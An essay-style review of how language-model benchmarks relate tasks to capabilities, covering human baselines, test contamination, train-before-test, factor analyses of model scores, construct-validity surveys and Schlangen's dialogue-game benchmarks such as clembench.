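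The first criterion addresses the problem in Schlangen's footnote by requiring data so free of accidental patterns that a system can come near human scores only by doing what the task is meant to test. Bowman and Dahl knew of no simple way to check this and believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria. The third requires more data as systems improve. A few thousand items are enough to detect a rise from 80 to 81 per cent, but detecting a rise from 98 to 98.1 takes about a hundred times as many. Even a benchmark that met every criterion would support a conclusion about only one task in one kind of text, without establishing the links between tasks that Schlangen wants.

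They reject the popular shortcut of keeping only items that a current model gets wrong. Bowman (2021) develops the objection in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. As long as a model makes any mistakes, someone can assemble a test on which it scores zero. Someone could also build such a test for a careful person, who will sometimes disagree with the majority. A low score on such a test therefore reveals little about a model's ability.

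Bowman complains more broadly that researchers often make language systems look worse than they are, commonly by citing failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could mislead reading systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 39 on the harder version of their test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, with roughly half the errors, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. In another example, BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's pronoun task when it had only a few training examples, whereas its successor DeBERTa reached 96 per cent accuracy on the same test set. Bowman argues that such underclaiming makes researchers less credible to people who can see that a system works, and leaves society less prepared for the effects of stronger systems.

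Similarly, the faults in SuperGLUE's human baseline weaken the claim that the systems of 2019 to 2023 outperformed people at understanding language, but they are not evidence that today's models lack the abilities in question.

Bowman also accepts that hype is a problem. His clearest example is a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation. He says it greatly overstated the system's achievement, given what people ordinarily expect of a human-level translator. In Schlangen's scheme, translation is a product task, so its value does not depend on an argument about capabilities. A parity claim about translation can therefore be about quality alone, and the way to test it is to have competent readers compare translations of realistic texts. Automatic scoring is a weak substitute because, as Declerck and colleagues note, people do not always prefer the system that scores higher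 on BLEU, a common automatic measure.

### Comparisons in 2026

Some human baselines still come from very few people. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning, including trick questions, reports a human score of 83.7 per cent from nine participants. Its website used to say that this was better than every model tested, including one that scored 81.9 per cent, but the team has since struck out that statement. With only nine participants, a two-point difference doesn't mean much, whichever side is ahead.

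Faulty benchmarks can also understate a model's ability. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, such as wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions. Benchmark errors accounted for 63 per cent of the supposed model failures they audited. The published scores were substantially lower than they should have been for the models' ability to solve clearly stated physics problems.

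In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) test how reliably models do things that most people find easy. For one of the 544 questions, models see a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answers them repeatedly. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 per cent when a family counted only if the model was right consistently across repeated tries and variants. They solved every family when success within four tries was enough, so they mostly lacked consistency. A comparison with people on this measure would have to hold people to the same rule, since they also occasionally slip on easy questions.

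The remaining errors are limited evidence about language for two reasons. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across the 18 models. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if any of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Bowman's warning about tests built from models' mistakes therefore applies in a milder form. The questions over-represent known weaknesses, so models' error rates on them are probably higher than on easy questions in general.

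## Has the missing link between tasks and capabilities been supplied?

Since Schlangen's paper, researchers have mostly moved to testing general-purpose language models, usually without first training them on the benchmark's examples. The model that answers SuperGLUE's question about Barq's root beer also writes letters and code for its users. It is therefore much closer to what Schlangen called an "otherwise functioning" learner, one that takes a test after acquiring its abilities elsewhere.

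Testing a model on a dataset it has not trained on removes a common source of shortcuts, because the model cannot have learned the patterns peculiar to that dataset. Using one general-purpose model also makes some transfer between tasks likely. BERT needed a separate copy for each GLUE task, whereas a general-purpose model attempts them all, presumably with abilities that serve more than one. Researchers can now reasonably ask whether a system possesses a capability, a question Schlangen had ruled out. All of this depends on what was in the model's training data.

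### Leaked questions and practice for the test

Contamination occurs when test items end up in the training data, so that a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) looked for it in 47 public models on four benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. They checked their measure on 74 models with a known amount of contamination. The measured effect was 0.187 for leaked test items and −0.012 for a control model trained only on the legitimate training data. Among the public models, contamination raised scores fairly evenly and seldom changed the ranking. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less so for comparisons with a human baseline, because the people who set it had not memorised the answers.

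*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a more blatant form. Researchers prompted four base models, which have had only pre-training, with a few items from each of 20 benchmarks. Some of the models wrote out other test items with their options and answers. The paper proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked item as wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right and 10 of those 80 had leaked, its score drops to 70. This probably overcorrects, since the model might have solved some of the ten anyway.

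Developers can also prepare a model for a kind of question without using the test items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this *training on the test task* and does not consider it malpractice. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, ranked pre-training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trained a small classifier to recognise the top tenth, and by default kept only the best-scoring 10 per cent of the text.

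Such preparation can look like greater ability. On MMLU, newer models seem to score higher than older ones for the same amount of pre-training computation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained all the models on the same task data before testing them, this advantage disappeared. Sudden jumps in accuracy at a certain model size, which researchers had called emergent abilities, also largely vanished, and accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes. So benchmark scores can understate the ability of unprepared models and overstate that of prepared ones.

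Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the correction into a general method. They gave 61 models the same fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They report that the average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that the average share of model pairs ranked in the same order on two benchmarks rose from 76 to 88 per cent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that needs no training data and brought the rankings on two sets of mathematical problems much closer together.

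The method may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a contest between developers that has no Nash equilibrium, so some developer can always gain by changing its strategy. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank by their underlying quality.

But train-before-test also brings back the arrangement Schlangen analysed, in which the benchmark provides both the training material and the test. It compares how well models can learn a task. Someone who wants to know what a model can do as released must still interpret the unadjusted score.

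### Does success on one task predict success on another?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to answer this, using 29 language models and 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on others. Burnell and colleagues looked for a few unobserved variables behind these correlations using factor analysis, which psychologists use on intelligence tests. Three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in scores, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text).

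The evidence was weak even for the models of the time. One standard index of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Seventeen of the 29 models came from OpenAI and Cohere, and many were different sizes or versions of the same system. The factors also do not match their names neatly. A toxic-comment detection task that Burnell had labelled as comprehension fell under the reasoning factor, while two deductive reasoning tasks were only weakly related to that factor.

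Even a strong correlation need not mean that two tasks require the same capability. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, scores in spelling and in the long jump would correlate, because older children do better at both. Among language models, size could play the part of age. In Burnell and colleagues' data, comprehension and reasoning correlated with each other at 0.51, and with the logarithm of model size at 0.70 and 0.51. The correlation that remains after allowing for size is

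(0.51 − 0.70 × 0.51) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.51²)) ≈ 0.25,

which is too small to distinguish from zero with only 29 models. This doesn't prove that the two have nothing in common. Larger models may do better at both because they have more of some capability that both require.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns (2025), tries to separate a system's size from its capabilities. Ordinary factor analysis leaves size out, so the main factor it finds is often a proxy for size. Observational scaling laws condense many scores into a few numbers and predict performance from those, but they ignore measurement error. In Kearns's *structured capabilities model*, a system's size influences its capabilities, which influence its scores, with some error.

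Kearns fitted all three to results from the public OpenLLM Leaderboard on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning and language problems. The new model fitted better than factor analysis, even on measures that penalise complexity, and no longer had a dominant factor that looked like model size. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than the scaling laws did.

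This comes closer to what Schlangen wanted, because it yields predictions about new tasks. But his *transferability* concerns a single model, whereas these correlations are calculated across many models. Scores on two tasks may correlate because the tasks share training data, an answer format or a shortcut. To show transfer, researchers have to change what a model learns on one task and see whether it improves at another.

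Researchers can also check whether several benchmarks for the same capability agree. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (*The Validity of Evaluation Results*, 2023) did this for compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In one dataset, SCAN, a system has to turn the command "turn left after jump twice" into the actions jump, jump, turn left. Sun and colleagues trained six types of model on four datasets, which they divided into training and test data in 18 ways in total, and ranked the models on each division. The average rank correlation (τ) between divisions was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs exceeded 0.7, their threshold for high agreement. Repeated runs on the same division had a τ of 0.76, so chance variation explains only part of the disagreement.

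Two pre-trained models, T5 and BART, scored similarly on the generalisation test of the COGS dataset (82.9 and 78.6 per cent) but very differently on the SCAN test that puts "jump" into new combinations (95.0 and 0.4 per cent). Model rankings depended more on where the data came from than on which definition of compositionality the test used. Datasets written by people agreed better with one another (0.54) than artificial ones did (0.22).

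A shared label is therefore poor evidence that two tests require the same capability. This result applies to the older kind of system, which learns each dataset separately. The choice of models may also explain part of the difference from the 0.76 found with train-before-test, since benchmarks rank models more similarly when the models differ greatly in overall strength.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, instead designed tasks on which the usual shortcut, reproducing familiar word patterns, leads to the wrong answer. They described invented languages to language models in words, without any example sentences, and asked for text that followed the rules. Correct answers looked unlike ordinary text. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning.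 At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules, most models did. Some outputs exactly matched the answer key for a complex translation.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that language models can form abstractions based on the meaning of an instruction, and reject the view that they only recombine surface patterns. The result also weakens the contrast Schlangen drew in 2020 between how people and models pick up new tasks, since the models in this study had only the intensional description of the task.

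The study shows that some models can do this under some conditions, and it does not claim that they understand as people do. Familiar patterns still influenced the outputs, and these initial results cover only some of the project's 14 rules. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the study is more likely to understate than overstate what current models can do.

### What benchmark creators state, and what no dataset can show

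Zimmerman and colleagues could build their test because they had said exactly which explanation they wanted to rule out. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark creators are this explicit. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. So only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) came with a widely accepted definition.

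Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered evidence of construct validity. The reviewers were lenient and counted, for instance, creators' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third (35.2 per cent) compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Creators of benchmarks are more explicit about definitions than Schlangen's complaint would suggest, but defining "reasoning" is easier than showing that a set of questions requires it.

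Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can measure general language understanding, however carefully its creators define it, because every dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world and finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

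Raji and colleagues also object that GLUE and SuperGLUE mix knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which is open-ended. A system could understand every sentence about Barq's root beer and still get the answer wrong because it doesn't know that Coca-Cola and Pepsi are rivals. They recommend using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as error analysis and systematic test suites, for broader questions.

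A benchmark's finite size is not a decisive objection by itself. A medical exam covers a tiny part of medicine, but a good result is still evidence of competence if the examiners chose the questions well. Raji and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out that GLUE's creators did not choose its tasks systematically, from a theory of the abilities involved. Schlangen had also asked for such a theory.

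### Dialogue games

In *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) replies to the objection about world knowledge. The designers of a dialogue game decide what the players talk about, and so how much the players need to know. For example, one player might describe a pattern of coloured squares while the other tries to reproduce it.

He also lists what he thinks a language user needs for understanding: knowledge of the language, the world and the situation, and a record of the conversation so far and of what the other participants believe and want. Four processes keep this information up to date and connected to the situation. One is conversational grounding, in which people make sure they understand each other. A household robot uses it when its owner sends it to fetch a box cutter from a drawer and it asks which drawer. The design of a game determines which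 abilities matter most. If the players see different pictures, they have to establish in words what they have in common.

Schlangen then orders games by complexity, which makes the curriculum idea of 2021 more concrete. A game becomes more complex if its environment changes continuously, if the players speak instead of typing, or if they have to negotiate instead of just identifying objects. If two models do equally well on one game, the better model is the one that scores higher on a more complex game. The order is only partial, however, so it doesn't determine whether a spoken game about identifying objects is more complex than a typed negotiation.

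Schlangen's group at Potsdam has put the approach into practice in clembench, a collection of games that language models play in text or with images. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, illustrate it with the word-guessing game Taboo, in which Llama-3.1-405B played both roles. A program called the Game Master gave the describer the target word "ugly" and told it not to use "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive". The describer's clue was something "not pleasing to the eye" that often makes a bad impression. The Game Master passed this clue to the guesser, which answered "eyesore". The Game Master then told the describer that the guess was wrong and asked for another clue. In the standard version, the pair loses if the guesser fails three times or the describer uses a forbidden word.

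The program can check whether the players followed the rules and reached the goal, so nobody has to write reference answers. The overall *clemscore* is the share of games a model completes without breaking the format, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games. A model that completes 90 per cent of its games with an average quality of 80 gets 72.

People who played four of the games averaged 86.93 for quality, with scores from 72 on the word puzzle Wordle to 100 on a game about identifying a target. The best model on the leaderboard that Schlangen and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 82.23 on the same games. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 14 games in 30 languages. In English, GPT-5.4 had a clemscore of 91.8 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 84.4, while seven models with downloadable weights scored between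 21.4 and 68.2. Since a clemscore cannot exceed the average quality, GPT-5.4's quality score must have been at least 91.8. This is higher than the human average of 86.93, but the two scores come from different sets of games.

The translated games also provide some evidence about transfer within a single model, because the rules are the same in every language. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese, about the same as in English. Mistral-Large-3 fell from 54.6 in English to 12.3 in Maltese, which means much of its ability in the English games did not carry over. Native speakers checked the translations in only six languages, not including Maltese, but GPT-5.4's score suggests that the Maltese games were playable.

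In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), including Schlangen, studied whether games track wider abilities. They compared seven clembench games with MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, using eight open-weight models. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had similar scores on the two question sets but very different scores on several games. Tests of working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games.

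Momentè and colleagues call the analysis of these correlations speculative. They had only eight models and tested about twenty correlations, so one would probably look significant by chance. A test that separates models more sharply also does not necessarily measure understanding better. Some models may do badly at the games because they break the format rules.

The demand that Schlangen made in 2021 also applies to games. He states which capabilities a game should require, but someone still has to show that players cannot win without them. His own group designed the game MeetUp to make people collaborate. Two players who cannot see each other move through a virtual environment and have to end up in the same room, but often one of them stopped moving and answered the other's questions. Games also differ in how well they control for world knowledge, and Hakimov and colleagues list Taboo among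 the games that mainly test knowledge of words and the world.

Schlangen recalls a further risk from the 1970s, when a program called SHRDLU conversed fluently about toy blocks, but critics objected that its world left out everything that makes understanding difficult. Researchers could check the link between a game and a capability by looking inside a model for the information the game supposedly requires, such as a record of what both players already know. Schlangen predicts that models that understand situated language will turn out to contain something like the representations he describes.

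Training offers a more direct test. *Playpen* (2025) turns 15 clembench games into an environment where language models can learn from the outcomes of their own play. Researchers can measure transferability by training a model on some games and testing it on others, or on tasks that are not games. But once developers train a model on clembench games, only the tasks they left out of training can show what it has learned beyond those games.
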